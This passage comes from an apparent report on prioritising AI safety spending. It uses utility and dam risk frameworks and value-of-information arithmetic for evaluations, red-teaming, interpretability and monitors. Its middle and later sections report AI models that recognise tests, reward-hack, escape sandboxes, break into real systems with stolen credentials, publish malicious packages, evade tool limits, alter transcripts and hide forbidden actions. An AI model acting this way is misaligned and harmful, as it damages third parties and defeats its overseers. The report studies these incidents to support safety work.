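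| Three behavioural tests | 20.1% |
| Two tests and a different method that catches half of all cases | 10.4% |

The third test adds almost nothing, so a safety lead could cut it. The different method misses half of all cases and looks much worse by itself, but adding it halves the chance of a miss if its results do not depend on how the model represents its situation. Some interpretability tools might meet this condition, as might careful study of the model's behavior in real use.

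The developer could also make the tests harder to recognise. If better realism cut the chance of recognition from 20 to 10 percent, two tests would miss the tendency 10.9 percent of the time. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic working environments for this purpose. The gain may not last, because each new model may be better at telling tests from real use, so the developer should budget for realism as a recurring cost.

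### Measuring how much safeguards share

There is little evidence on how often AI safeguards miss the same cases. The results on evaluation awareness suggest a common cause, but they do not give β for any pair of safeguards. In Google DeepMind's monitoring system, a probe and a language model together did better than the language model alone, so the language model must make some mistakes that the probe avoids. This result does not show how many mistakes they share.

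Nuclear engineers often start from average ratios in databases of failures at many plants and adjust them for their own equipment. An AI developer would have to start from its own records. It can run two safeguards on the same 1,000 known attacks and count how many both miss. If each misses 100 and their failures are independent, about 10 attacks should get past both. If one fifth of each safeguard's failures came from a shared cause, the number would be about 26, and at four fifths it would be about 80. This takes little staff time if the test set already exists, but many developers would have to run the second safeguard on the same attacks as the first, not only on its own set of cases.

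A small sample gives only a rough estimate of overlap. If one safeguard missed 20 attacks and the other also missed 5 of them, the true overlap could be anywhere from 9 to 49 percent. A fixed test set may also understate the overlap, because attackers search for whatever gets past every layer.

Two safeguards can miss the same attacks without sharing a flaw, because some attacks are hard for any method to catch. Suppose a tenth of attacks are hard, and each safeguard misses 55 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest, or 10 percent overall. Even if their misses are otherwise independent, 3.3 percent of attacks get past both, more than three times the 1 percent expected under full independence. A safety lead without measurements should therefore not assume that β is zero.

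Some shared causes of failure can be identified without testing. Two filters may have been trained on the same examples, or a monitor may be a copy of the model it watches. One model may write the evaluations, train the filters and review the alerts, so a weakness in it affects all three. Staffing can also be a shared cause. If the same two engineers keep every monitoring system running, losing them disables all of those systems, even if their software differs.

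### One large team or several small ones

Different methods need different specialists, and every team has some fixed work, such as maintaining its tools and answering urgent alerts. If a developer has 12 people and each team needs two of them for fixed work, one team has ten people left to improve its safeguard, two teams have eight between them, and three teams have six. In the next table, each safeguard is assumed to miss 10 percent of attacks when there is one team, 20 percent when there are two, and 30 percent when there are three.

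| Teams | Each safeguard misses | All miss, if no failures are shared | If 30% are shared | If 50% are shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 12 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two of six | 20% | 4% | 8% | 11% |
| Three of four | 30% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 15.3% |

Three teams are best only if their safeguards fail for mostly separate reasons. When the causes of failure overlap by 30 percent, two teams do better, and at 50 percent the developer should put everyone on one method. The exact thresholds depend on the assumed miss rates, but the benefit of splitting staff shrinks as the overlap grows. Three teams that test the same model in similar staged scenarios would therefore gain little from working on separate methods.

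A staff cut strengthens the case for having fewer teams. A team of four that loses two people has only enough staff for its fixed work and stops improving, while a team of 12 can lose two and keep improving. If one of three teams must close, the safety lead should compare what each remaining pair would miss together. This may mean closing the team with the best individual record because another team catches most of the same cases.

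Outside testers can bring different assumptions without using much of the developer's staff time, and they may think of scenarios that the developer's own teams overlooked. But if they also rely on staged scenarios, the model may recognise those too, and paying for outside testing would not remove the shared cause of failure.

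## Evaluations, red-teaming and interpretability as sources of information

An evaluation that reveals a dangerous ability lowers the risk only if someone acts on the result, for example by delaying the release or adding a filter. It would therefore score zero if mitigations were ranked by how much risk each removes directly. A safety lead who followed such a ranking would cut evaluations first, along with most interpretability work and much red-teaming, and would then have to choose filters and monitors without knowing what the model can do.

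### How utilities account for inspections

The CPUC counts such work as a foundational activity if it supports at least two mitigations or two risks. It defines a benefit as a reduction in risk, so a foundational activity has no benefit under that definition. The ranking by benefit-cost ratio covers only mitigations and existing controls, so foundational activities don't come last in it. Southern California Edison describes them in a separate section for each risk.

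The framework has no rule for dividing the cost of a foundational activity among the mitigations that depend on it, and an obvious way of dividing it can go wrong. For example, three mitigations might each cost $4 million and all need the same $6 million system for storing and searching transcripts.

| Mitigation | Risk removed | Ratio on its own cost | Ratio with a third of the system | Ratio with half of the system |
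|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $11 million | 2.75 | 1.83 | 1.57 |
| B | $6.5 million | 1.63 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| C | $5 million | 1.25 | 0.83 | Already cut |

If the safety lead splits the system's cost equally, C's ratio falls below one and C gets cut. A and B then each carry half the cost, and B's ratio falls below one too. A alone removes $11 million of risk for $10 million, a net gain of $1 million, compared with $4.5 million if all three had been kept. To avoid this, the safety lead can list the system as a separate item that removes no risk, count its cost once, and allow A, B and C only if the system is funded.

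Owners often count an inspection together with the repair it leads to. Edison's plan for its dams has a single maintenance item for testing, inspection and repair, so a reader can't tell what the inspections alone are worth. An invented example shows why combining them makes sense. A company has 1,000 old poles, of which 100 are rotten inside. Replacing a pole costs £2,000 and removes £10,000 of risk if the pole was rotten, but almost none if it was sound.

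| Plan | Cost | Risk removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace every pole | £2 million | £1 million | 0.5 |
| Inspect every pole for £100, then replace the rotten ones | £300,000 | £1 million | 3.3 |

A manager who cut the inspections because they remove no risk would also lose the replacements, which are not worth doing blindly.

The value of information also depends on when it arrives. Edison studied how climate change might affect floods at its Vermillion Valley Dam, where it was already planning to rebuild the spillway. It found that expected conditions would hardly change but the most extreme storms could become more intense, and it used this result in its designs. The same study would have been worth much less after construction, since such projects can take decades.

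### The value of information

The *value of information* is the expected gain from choosing after a test result instead of before it:

Value of information = expected loss from the best choice without the test − expected loss if the choice can depend on the result

Suppose a developer's new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 units, and delaying any model causes a loss of 5. Without a test, the expected loss is 10 units from releasing and 5 from delaying, so the developer should delay.

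Now suppose a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones.

| Result | Model is dangerous | Model is safe | Best choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8% | 9% | Delay | 17% × 5 = 0.85 |
| Passed | 2% | 81% | Release | 2% × 100 = 2 |

The expected loss falls from 5 to 2.85, so the test is worth 2.15. The developer should spend no more than that on it, counting both chips and staff. A perfect test would leave a loss of 0.5 and be worth 4.5, which is the most any information could be worth here.

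If the test catches only 40 percent of dangerous models, a model that passes still has a 6.9 percent chance of being dangerous. The expected loss from releasing it is 6.9, which is more than the loss from a delay. The developer should therefore delay whatever the result, so the test has no value. At this false-alarm rate, a test has to catch more than about 57 percent of dangerous models to have any value.

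A weak test can make things worse. If executives treat a pass on the 40 percent test as permission to release, the expected loss rises from 5 without the test to 6.65. The increase comes from how they use the result, but a safety lead who expects them to use it that way should count the harm when deciding whether to run the test.

The value of a test also depends on what the developer believed beforehand. For the 80 percent test, the results are as follows.

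| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice without the test | Loss without the test | Loss with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2% | Release | 2.00 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 4% | Release | 4.00 | 1.44 | 2.56 |
| 10% | Delay | 5.00 | 2.85 | 2.15 |
| 50% | Delay | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |

If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous, it is probably safe enough to release even when the test flags it. At 50 percent, passing the test does not make it safe enough. The test's value peaks at about 3.3 when the chance is 5 percent, the point at which releasing and delaying have equal expected losses. A safety lead who is short of testers therefore gains most by assigning them to the models whose release is a close call, which are not always the most alarming ones.

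Tests that inform the same decision need to be scored together, like mitigations that strengthen each other. Two independent 40 percent tests are each worth nothing alone, but the pair is worth about 0.2 if the developer releases only models that pass both. Three such tests are worth about 1.2 together. The gain is smaller if the tests share a weakness, such as a model's ability to recognise them.

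### When an evaluation changes a decision

Even an accurate evaluation cannot improve a release decision if the company would release the model whatever the result. The safety lead can easily check this before the test by asking executives what they would do after each possible result. If the answers are all the same, the test is a good candidate for cutting, unless the law requires it.

A developer usually has more choices than release or delay. Suppose it can also release the model with extra monitoring, which costs 2 and lowers the harm from a dangerous model from 100 to 20. Without any test, this is now the best choice, with an expected loss of 4. The 80 percent test is worth only 1.15, because the developer has a better option without it. But the 40 percent test is now worth about 0.4, because the developer can delay the models it flags and release the rest with monitoring. Cutting monitoring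 can therefore change which evaluations are worth keeping.

In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff saw signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards in training without doing the task properly. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. Because of this finding, the company threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier version, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

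Nobody can observe what would have happened without the monitoring, but Anthropic later ran an experiment that gives some idea. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed such cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (an isolated test environment) and attacked other companies' systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment used far more flawed environments than a normal training run would, so it is better evidence of the kind of harm the monitoring may prevent than of the amount.

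The same account shows how a shortage of staff can waste information. Automated checks flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and by spring problems were arriving faster than staff could fix them. In April Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of them and put those back only after repairs. It also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

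In the release example, if reviewers wrongly dismiss a quarter of the correct flags, the test catches 60 percent of dangerous models instead of 80, and its value drops from 2.15 to 0.25. Even if the reviewers also remove half of the false alarms, its value is only about 0.5. Cutting the staff who read the results while still running the evaluations could therefore lose most of the evaluations' value and save little compute.

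### Red-teaming also leads to repairs

Like an evaluation, red-teaming can inform a release decision, but it also gives engineers specific flaws to fix. Anthropic, for example, has its pre-release models try to escape from the software that isolates them, so that it can find and patch weaknesses in that software.

The value of a repair depends on whether an attacker would have found the flaw. Suppose a red team finds ten flaws in a filter, attackers had a 30 percent chance of finding each one, and each flaw they found would have cost $5 million. Fixing all ten reduces expected losses by $15 million. If engineers have time to fix only six before release, the reduction is $9 million.

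When engineers already have four flaws waiting to be repaired, another exercise that finds ten similar ones removes no further risk, because repairs are limited by the engineers' time. A safety lead who has replaced human testers with an automated system could easily end up in this position, since the system can find flaws faster than people can repair them. It might be better to run the system less often and move some of the remaining testers to repairs. Finding more flaws still has some value if they are worse than the ones on the list, or if executives would agree to delay because there are so many.

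Rerunning the old attacks after a repair is another use of red-teaming that takes few people. It confirms that the repair works and can catch a later change that reopens the flaw.

### Interpretability as a long-term investment

Some interpretability work already informs decisions. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives an example from Anthropic in a talk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to behave perfectly in tests for misalignment, but it had recognised that it was being tested. Researchers compared the model's activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user. Subtracting the difference made the model less likely to think it was in a test, so the tests became informative again. Nanda points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this method was extremely simple and owed nothing to the field's long effort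 to understand models completely.

Nanda also describes a decision that better tools could improve. If a model inserts a security flaw into monitoring code, it may be malicious or just confused. Malice could justify halting its use, while confusion might call for a small fix. A tool that distinguishes between them has a high value of information because the two responses differ so much in cost.

Anthropic's interpretability team now favours work that can help within 18 months, partly because of the need to investigate AI misbehaviour. In the team's December 2026 update, Lindsey notes that AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Lindsey also cites the decline in written reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6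 Sol's.

The other reasons are that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while work on tools that translate internal activity into text has progressed well. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The team is continuing some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training.

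An 18-month window is sensible when models change this quickly, because a tool that takes five years may arrive after the models it was meant for. But a strict cut-off gives a project that would produce useful results in 24 months the same score as one that never will. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a possible benefit of long-term research. Researchers can currently learn that a jailbreak exists only by finding it, but if they could see what information a model contains and what makes the model reveal it, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. No current filter comes close to that, so even a small chance of success could be worth a lot.

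People in the field disagree about how large that chance is. According to an October 2026 report relayed by Newsroom America, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in an essay that neural networks may be easier to understand than most people think, and other researchers responded with both praise and scepticism.

OpenAI's July incident, in which its models broke into Hugging Face, supports both sides. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. It could not query the main model involved, and neither its report nor OpenAI's mentions any reading of the model's activations. James Henry, who collected these details on his blog, argues in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) that this was partly because the tools for such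 a case are still immature, and that this is a reason to develop them.

However, Henry also quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitor wasn't running, so the quickest way to prevent that incident would have been to switch it on, which required no breakthrough in interpretability. A safety lead should not leave such gaps open to protect long-term research, though the altered transcripts suggest that a monitor that reads only text will eventually stop being enough.

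Long-term research is easier to defend if the developer can stop it early. Suppose a three-year programme costs $2 million a year and has a 5 percent chance of producing a tool worth $100 million. Committing to all three years costs $6 million for an expected benefit of $5 million, an expected loss of $1 million. But suppose the first year shows whether the idea is one of the 10 percent that have an even chance of success, and the developer stops if it isn't. The expected cost falls to $2 million plus 10 percent of $4 million, or $2.4 million. The expected benefit is still $5 million, so the programme now has an expected gain of $2.6 million.

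Nanda's team works similarly but over much shorter periods. Researchers follow their curiosity for about two weeks, then look for an objective task to test whether they have found anything true and useful. The team adopted this approach after spending most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking activations into interpretable parts. For the first half of that year, the team measured how well the technique reconstructed a model's activations and learned little. It then tried practical tasks and found that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations but worse than simpler methods at detecting a known concept.

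Two weeks is too short to judge some ideas, and practical tasks favour research that resembles existing tools. A developer could therefore keep a few people on longer projects with yearly reviews. If it dismisses all of them, rebuilding the team may take years, so the saving from a one-year cut could be small compared with the loss.

A smaller developer may be able to leave the basic research to others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the code for the tool that translates activations into text, and trained versions for popular open models. In one benchmark, AI agents with this tool were better at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed without access to its training data. A company that adopts the method still needs researchers and compute to train the tool on its own models and interpret the results.

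### When a test causes harm

Testing can also add risk, because developers often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and they test it before they know how it will behave.

After OpenAI disclosed its July incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of these runs. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems.

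That is one run in about 23,500. If the runs were independent, 10,000 of them would have about a 35 percent chance of producing at least one break-in. The rate depended on the faulty set-up, so it should fall once the developer fixes that, but other set-ups can be much worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

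Models can also take unintended actions during ordinary tasks. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of such actions on real websites and systems. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and the White House, and considered the impact minimal.

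A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that the cases described in detail came from tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and form filling. In most of them, Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. It also thought clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures.

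The safety lead should subtract such harm from the value of a test:

Net value = value of information − cost of compute and staff − expected harm from the test

In the release example, the 80 percent test was worth 2.15. If it has a 2 percent chance of causing an incident with a harm of 50, the expected harm is 1, which leaves 1.15 before subtracting compute and staff. Cutting the internet connection might remove that risk but make the test less realistic. If the isolated test catches only 70 percent of dangerous models, it is worth 1.20. The two versions are so close in value that a slightly larger loss of realism would make the connected test the better choice. Anthropic acknowledges this trade-off and calls for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk.

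Precautions can improve both sides of the comparison, but they use resources. Anthropic now asks partners who test its models without the usual cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, check that each task can be solved, and monitor every run in real time. Writing clear limits into the instructions takes very little time, but other measures take much more, so a team that loses staff may have to run fewer dangerous tests to run the remaining ones safely.

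Searching for past harm also takes resources. Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts, and the company later found a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as serious. Checking transcripts while a test is running can stop an incident that a search months later would only reveal.

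Most of this harm falls on outsiders, so the safety lead should count their losses in full. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the break-in.

### What tests are worth to outsiders

A company's own decisions are too narrow a basis for valuing a test, because other people may use the result too. Regulators may use it to decide whether to intervene, customers to decide whether to buy, and other developers to look for the same problem in their own models. For example, OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July 2026. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by the next. Without OpenAI's report, those incidents might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both companies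 slowed or paused some training and releases.

The value-of-information method can count benefits to outsiders if the safety lead adds up a result's value across every decision it could affect. Suppose an evaluation uses 0.5 units of budget and is worth 0.25 units to the developer and 0.25 to each of five other companies. A developer that considers only itself would cut the evaluation, although its total value is 1.5 units, three times the budget it uses. The companies could split the 0.5 units between them, or the developer could keep the evaluation and record that most of its value goes to other companies.

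Outsiders gain from an evaluation only if they receive the result and might act on it. An evaluation is less useful to a regulator that can't stop a release. A customer who would buy the model whatever the result gains nothing, even if a good score is reassuring. A published good result is also weaker evidence if the developer would have withheld a bad one.

An outside review can make a developer's findings more credible. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, like OpenAI, said it would work with METR on an independent review of its incidents. Such reviews take some of the developer's staff time, because outsiders need transcripts, access to models and answers to their questions. If a safety lead must choose between running another internal test and supporting an outside review of an existing one, the review may be worth more, even if it finds nothing the company didn't already know.

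## Minimum spending and tolerable risk

Ranking by benefit-cost ratio would cut every measure that removes less than a dollar of risk for each dollar spent. Infrastructure owners keep some of these measures anyway, often because a regulator requires them. A *floor* protects a particular activity or amount of spending from cuts. A risk tolerance limits how much risk may remain, which can require work whose benefit-cost ratio is too low to be funded under a ranking.

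### Why Edison keeps measures with ratios below one

In its June 2026 presentation, Southern California Edison defended dam and public-safety measures whose ratios are below one. The law requires some of them, such as marking buried cables before anyone digs nearby. The company considers public awareness campaigns prudent in areas where the population is growing or changing. Dam failures are rare but severe, and Edison could lose its licence if it broke the safety rules. It also notes that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydropower dams, considers more than the ratio, including best practice, public concern and whether a measure's cost is out of proportion to its benefit.

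A legal duty determines what Edison must do, but does not show that the work is worth its cost. Severity alone doesn't justify a low ratio either, because the ratio already includes it. Severity supports spending more than the ratio alone would justify if the estimate is probably too low, or if people think one enormous loss is worse than many small ones with the same total. A utility can't use the second argument if its calculation already gives large losses extra weight.

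A low ratio can also reflect a lack of data. Vehicles hitting poles cause nearly 90 percent of the public-safety incidents in Edison's analysis, so the company has put crash cushions on six poles that drivers had hit often. In June 2026 a vehicle struck one of the six, and nobody was hurt and no customer lost power. One collision proves little, but a trial on six poles is a cheap way to find out whether a larger programme would be worthwhile.

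The CPUC is considering whether to require a ratio of at least 1.0 before a utility may invest in a measure. It has also asked whether to exempt work required by law and whether to count unquantifiable benefits.

### ALARP and gross disproportion

Under the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) principle, an owner must keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next measure is *grossly disproportionate* to its benefit. The test goes back to a 1949 English court case about a miner killed in a rock fall. The test favours safety because an owner can reject a measure only by showing that its cost far exceeds its benefit.

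With a disproportion factor D, the rule is:

Carry out the measure unless cost > D × benefit

This is the same as requiring every measure with a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1/D.

| Disproportion factor | Lowest ratio that still requires action | Most an owner must spend to remove $1 million of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cost-benefit test) | 1.0 | $1 million |
| 3 | 0.33 | $3 million |
| 10 | 0.1 | $10 million |

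British electricity companies already multiply the value of preventing a death by 6.25, so they would count the same preference twice if they also applied D to the result.

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, also sets outer limits. It generally considers a risk unacceptable if a member of the public has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from it each year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million. ALARP matters most between these limits.

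Under British ALARP guidance, whether a particular company can afford a measure doesn't affect whether the measure is required, so a 15 percent budget cut doesn't remove an existing requirement. An owner can use ALARP to determine that its budget is too small, but not to choose which required measure to drop.

### How dam owners chart tolerable risk

The US Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, which own many of the country's largest dams, compare each dam with limits on a chart. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths and the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency, both in tenfold steps. A diagonal line marks the limit:

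Highest tolerable frequency = 0.001 / number of deaths

| Deaths | Highest tolerable frequency |
|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 10,000 years |
| 100 | Once in 100,000 years |
| 1,000 | Once in a million years |

The Corps plots the chance of an accident that kills at least a given number of people, while the Bureau plots the chance of failure against the average number of deaths. Both also want the yearly chance of failure to be below about 1 in 10,000, however few people live downstream. They use these limits to decide how urgently to act, and a dam within the limits may still need work under ALARP.

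A hypothetical dam shows why such a chart can require a measure with a low benefit-cost ratio. The dam has a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing each year, and a failure would kill 100 people and destroy $500 million of property. The expected loss of life is 0.005 deaths a year, five times the limit. A $20 million repair would cut the chance of failure by 90% and bring the dam within the limit.

At $15 million per life, the repair removes $67,500 a year of risk to people and $22,500 a year of risk to property. Over 50 years, without discounting, that comes to $4.5 million, a benefit-cost ratio of about 0.23. The repair would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, and it would also fail ALARP with a factor of 3. It would still be needed under the chart, because the people downstream face more risk than the agencies consider tolerable.

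The slope of the line reflects a judgement about how much rarer larger accidents must be. Every point on this diagonal has the same expected loss, 0.001 lives a year, so one accident with 1,000 deaths counts the same as 100 accidents with ten deaths each. Dutch guidelines for hazardous industrial sites use a steeper line, on which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. The CPUC's staff once proposed limits for utilities based on curves of constant expected loss, and according to the CPUC, PG&E objected that these limits would permit events with very large losses.

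The charts are hard to apply to AI catastrophes. If the diagonal were extended to accidents that kill a million people, it would allow one such accident every billion years. No test of a model could come close to demonstrating a risk that low, and the Corps itself judges case by case any dam that could kill more than 1,000 people.

### California's dispute over a limit

California's utilities have no explicit risk tolerance. The California Public Utilities Commission observed in August 2025 that the tolerance is in effect whatever risk remains after a utility's proposed measures, which may not match what customers want. Its staff had suggested a forum of interested groups that would agree on a limit on behalf of all Californians. Nearly every party opposed this, partly because they doubted such a forum could represent residents or reach agreement. The commission postponed the question.

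The California Public Utilities Commission's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Refine the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2026) opened a proceeding on 30 April. Cost is a large part of the dispute because wildfire prevention and liability add about $250 to $490 a year to a typical household's electricity bill.

The parties disagree about whether a limit can work. Southern California Edison (2026) opposes a rigid standard but would accept a flexible framework, since utilities differ in their equipment, risks and ability to absorb losses. The Utility Reform Network (2026) doubts that either would help. It argues that tolerance depends on each customer's income, personality and distance from dangerous equipment. Combining these into one number, it says, would take a "black box" of calculations that the utilities could dominate. The Mussey Grade Road Alliance (2026), from an area that lost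 two-thirds of its homes in a 2003 wildfire, wants the regulator to lead. It says utilities benefit from a tolerance close to zero, and wants any proposal to identify which groups bear the remaining risk and which bear the cost of reducing it.

They also disagree about whether affordability belongs in the definition. The Utility Reform Network would replace the risk limit with a limit on spending and have utilities remove as much risk as possible within it. The Public Advocates Office (2026), which represents customers, would treat each of the four required budget portfolios as a different risk tolerance. If customers can't afford the ideal level of risk, the office suggests reconsidering that level or finding a cheaper way to pay for it.

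Deriving the tolerable risk from the budget would take bills into account from the start, but a tolerance set this way can never show that the budget is too small. Suppose the portfolios at 85 and 100 percent of the proposed budget leave $260 million and $220 million of risk a year. Both pass if the tolerance for each portfolio is simply the risk it leaves. An independent limit of $200 million would rule out both, and the regulator would have to approve more money or openly accept the excess.

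Edison replies that a cheaper system may cost customers more in the end. It compares less than $5 billion of approved spending on burying lines with tens of billions of dollars in wildfire damage over eight years. Unlike a benefit-cost ratio, that comparison doesn't estimate how much of the damage burying the lines would have prevented.

The regulator has also suggested comparing utility risk with dangers people accept in daily life, such as car accidents and house fires. The Mussey Grade Road Alliance warns that people may tolerate some risks more than others, and prefers a comparison with other wildfires. Power lines start less than 10 percent of California's wildfires, but those fires have caused most of the deaths and property losses. The group thinks the remaining risk from power lines might be tolerable once it is well below the risk from all other wildfires.

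Other industries offer no standard number to copy. Southern California Edison, PG&E, SoCalGas and SDG&E's *Joint Survey Report Regarding Risk Tolerance Approaches* (2026) found that regulators often set basic thresholds and companies add their own, but the US aviation regulator requires a process for managing risk and sets no fixed limit. The utilities also stress that aviation and nuclear regulators try to prevent catastrophes, not just manage the average loss. That appears true, but it also supports the utilities' case for larger budgets. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Directing Filing of Additional Information Within 10 Days* (2026) ordered the utilities to explain whether they had used any of the surveyed approaches in their own filings.

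The CPUC told its staff to produce a new proposal by 16 November 2026 and aims for a proposed decision in the last quarter of 2027. Until then, the state can require a utility to show the best portfolio for a budget without limiting how much risk that portfolio leaves.

### What binds AI developers

AI developers face both laws and voluntary promises. A safety lead planning a cut needs to know whether each law or promise requires a particular activity, a particular outcome or a minimum budget.

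The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies that provide these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering. The Act sets no numerical limit on risk and no minimum budget. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

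The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its commitment on resources comes closest of these rules to setting a minimum budget. Senior management must oversee whether the people responsible for systemic risk have appropriate staff, funding, computing and access to information. The code specifies no amounts, so a 15 percent cut does not automatically break the commitment. But because the code lists staff and computing separately, a company can't make up for a shortage of investigators with spare computing. Before a cut, a safety lead could ask management to confirm in writing that enough of each resource will remain.

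The code also requires each company to define how much risk it will accept, with a safety margin, and not to proceed if a model's risk exceeds that level. This requirement limits the risk itself, but the company writes the criteria for deciding what is acceptable.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, and send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers choose the thresholds and safeguards themselves. They can weaken their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Penalties are at most $1 million per violation. The EU Act is a much stronger deterrent because its maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in turnover is €300 million.

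New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have set a limit on acceptable risk by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law dropped that ban and mostly follows California's approach, though its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's.

Companies' own frameworks usually tie safeguards to what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with "High" capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. It allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase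 the overall risk.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause training or release if its safeguards were not ready for a model's capabilities. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

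| Rule | Activity | Outcome | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure models | No numerical limit | None |
| EU code of practice | Assess risk by set steps | Risk must meet the company's own criteria | Appropriate people, money and compute, but no set amount |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | None set by the state | None |
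| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | None set by the state | None |
| OpenAI's framework | Add safeguards at set capability levels | Sufficiently low risk, as judged by OpenAI | None |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Publish safety goals and risk reports | No unconditional promise to pause | None |

Most of these rules protect spending on testing and reporting better than spending on filters or staff who investigate alerts. A safety lead who cuts everything the rules don't name could comply with all of them and still increase risk.

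### When floors help and when they waste resources

A spending floor can guard against bad estimates. Suppose a monitor costs $5 million a year and would halve the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. If the safety lead's best guess is a yearly chance of 0.005 percent, the monitor removes $2.5 million of risk and has a benefit-cost ratio of 0.5. If the true chance is ten times higher, it removes $25 million and has a ratio of 5. The monitor is worth keeping if there is more than about an 11 percent chance that the higher figure is right.

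A safety lead could reach this answer without a floor by averaging the two possibilities instead of using the best guess. Floors are more useful for resisting pressure to cut safety spending. Developers have weak commercial reasons to prevent rare harm to strangers, and an executive who needs chips this quarter can always find a reason to doubt an estimate. If a published rule protects the monitor's compute, the executive has to change the rule before taking the chips, and others may notice.

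But a floor can also preserve work that no longer helps. Suppose a floor protects the work of 30 people on a team of 100, and ten of them run tests that every new model now passes easily. If the team must lose 15 people, the floor forces it to cut all 15 from the other 70, when it could otherwise cut those ten and only five people who do useful work.

A safety floor that names a benchmark becomes outdated when models solve it. A budget floor lasts longer, but a company can meet it by relabelling other research as safety work. It may also protect the wrong resource, since a guaranteed share of compute achieves little without people to use it. An outcome floor avoids these problems if someone can measure the outcome, which is possible for common fraud but not yet for loss of control.

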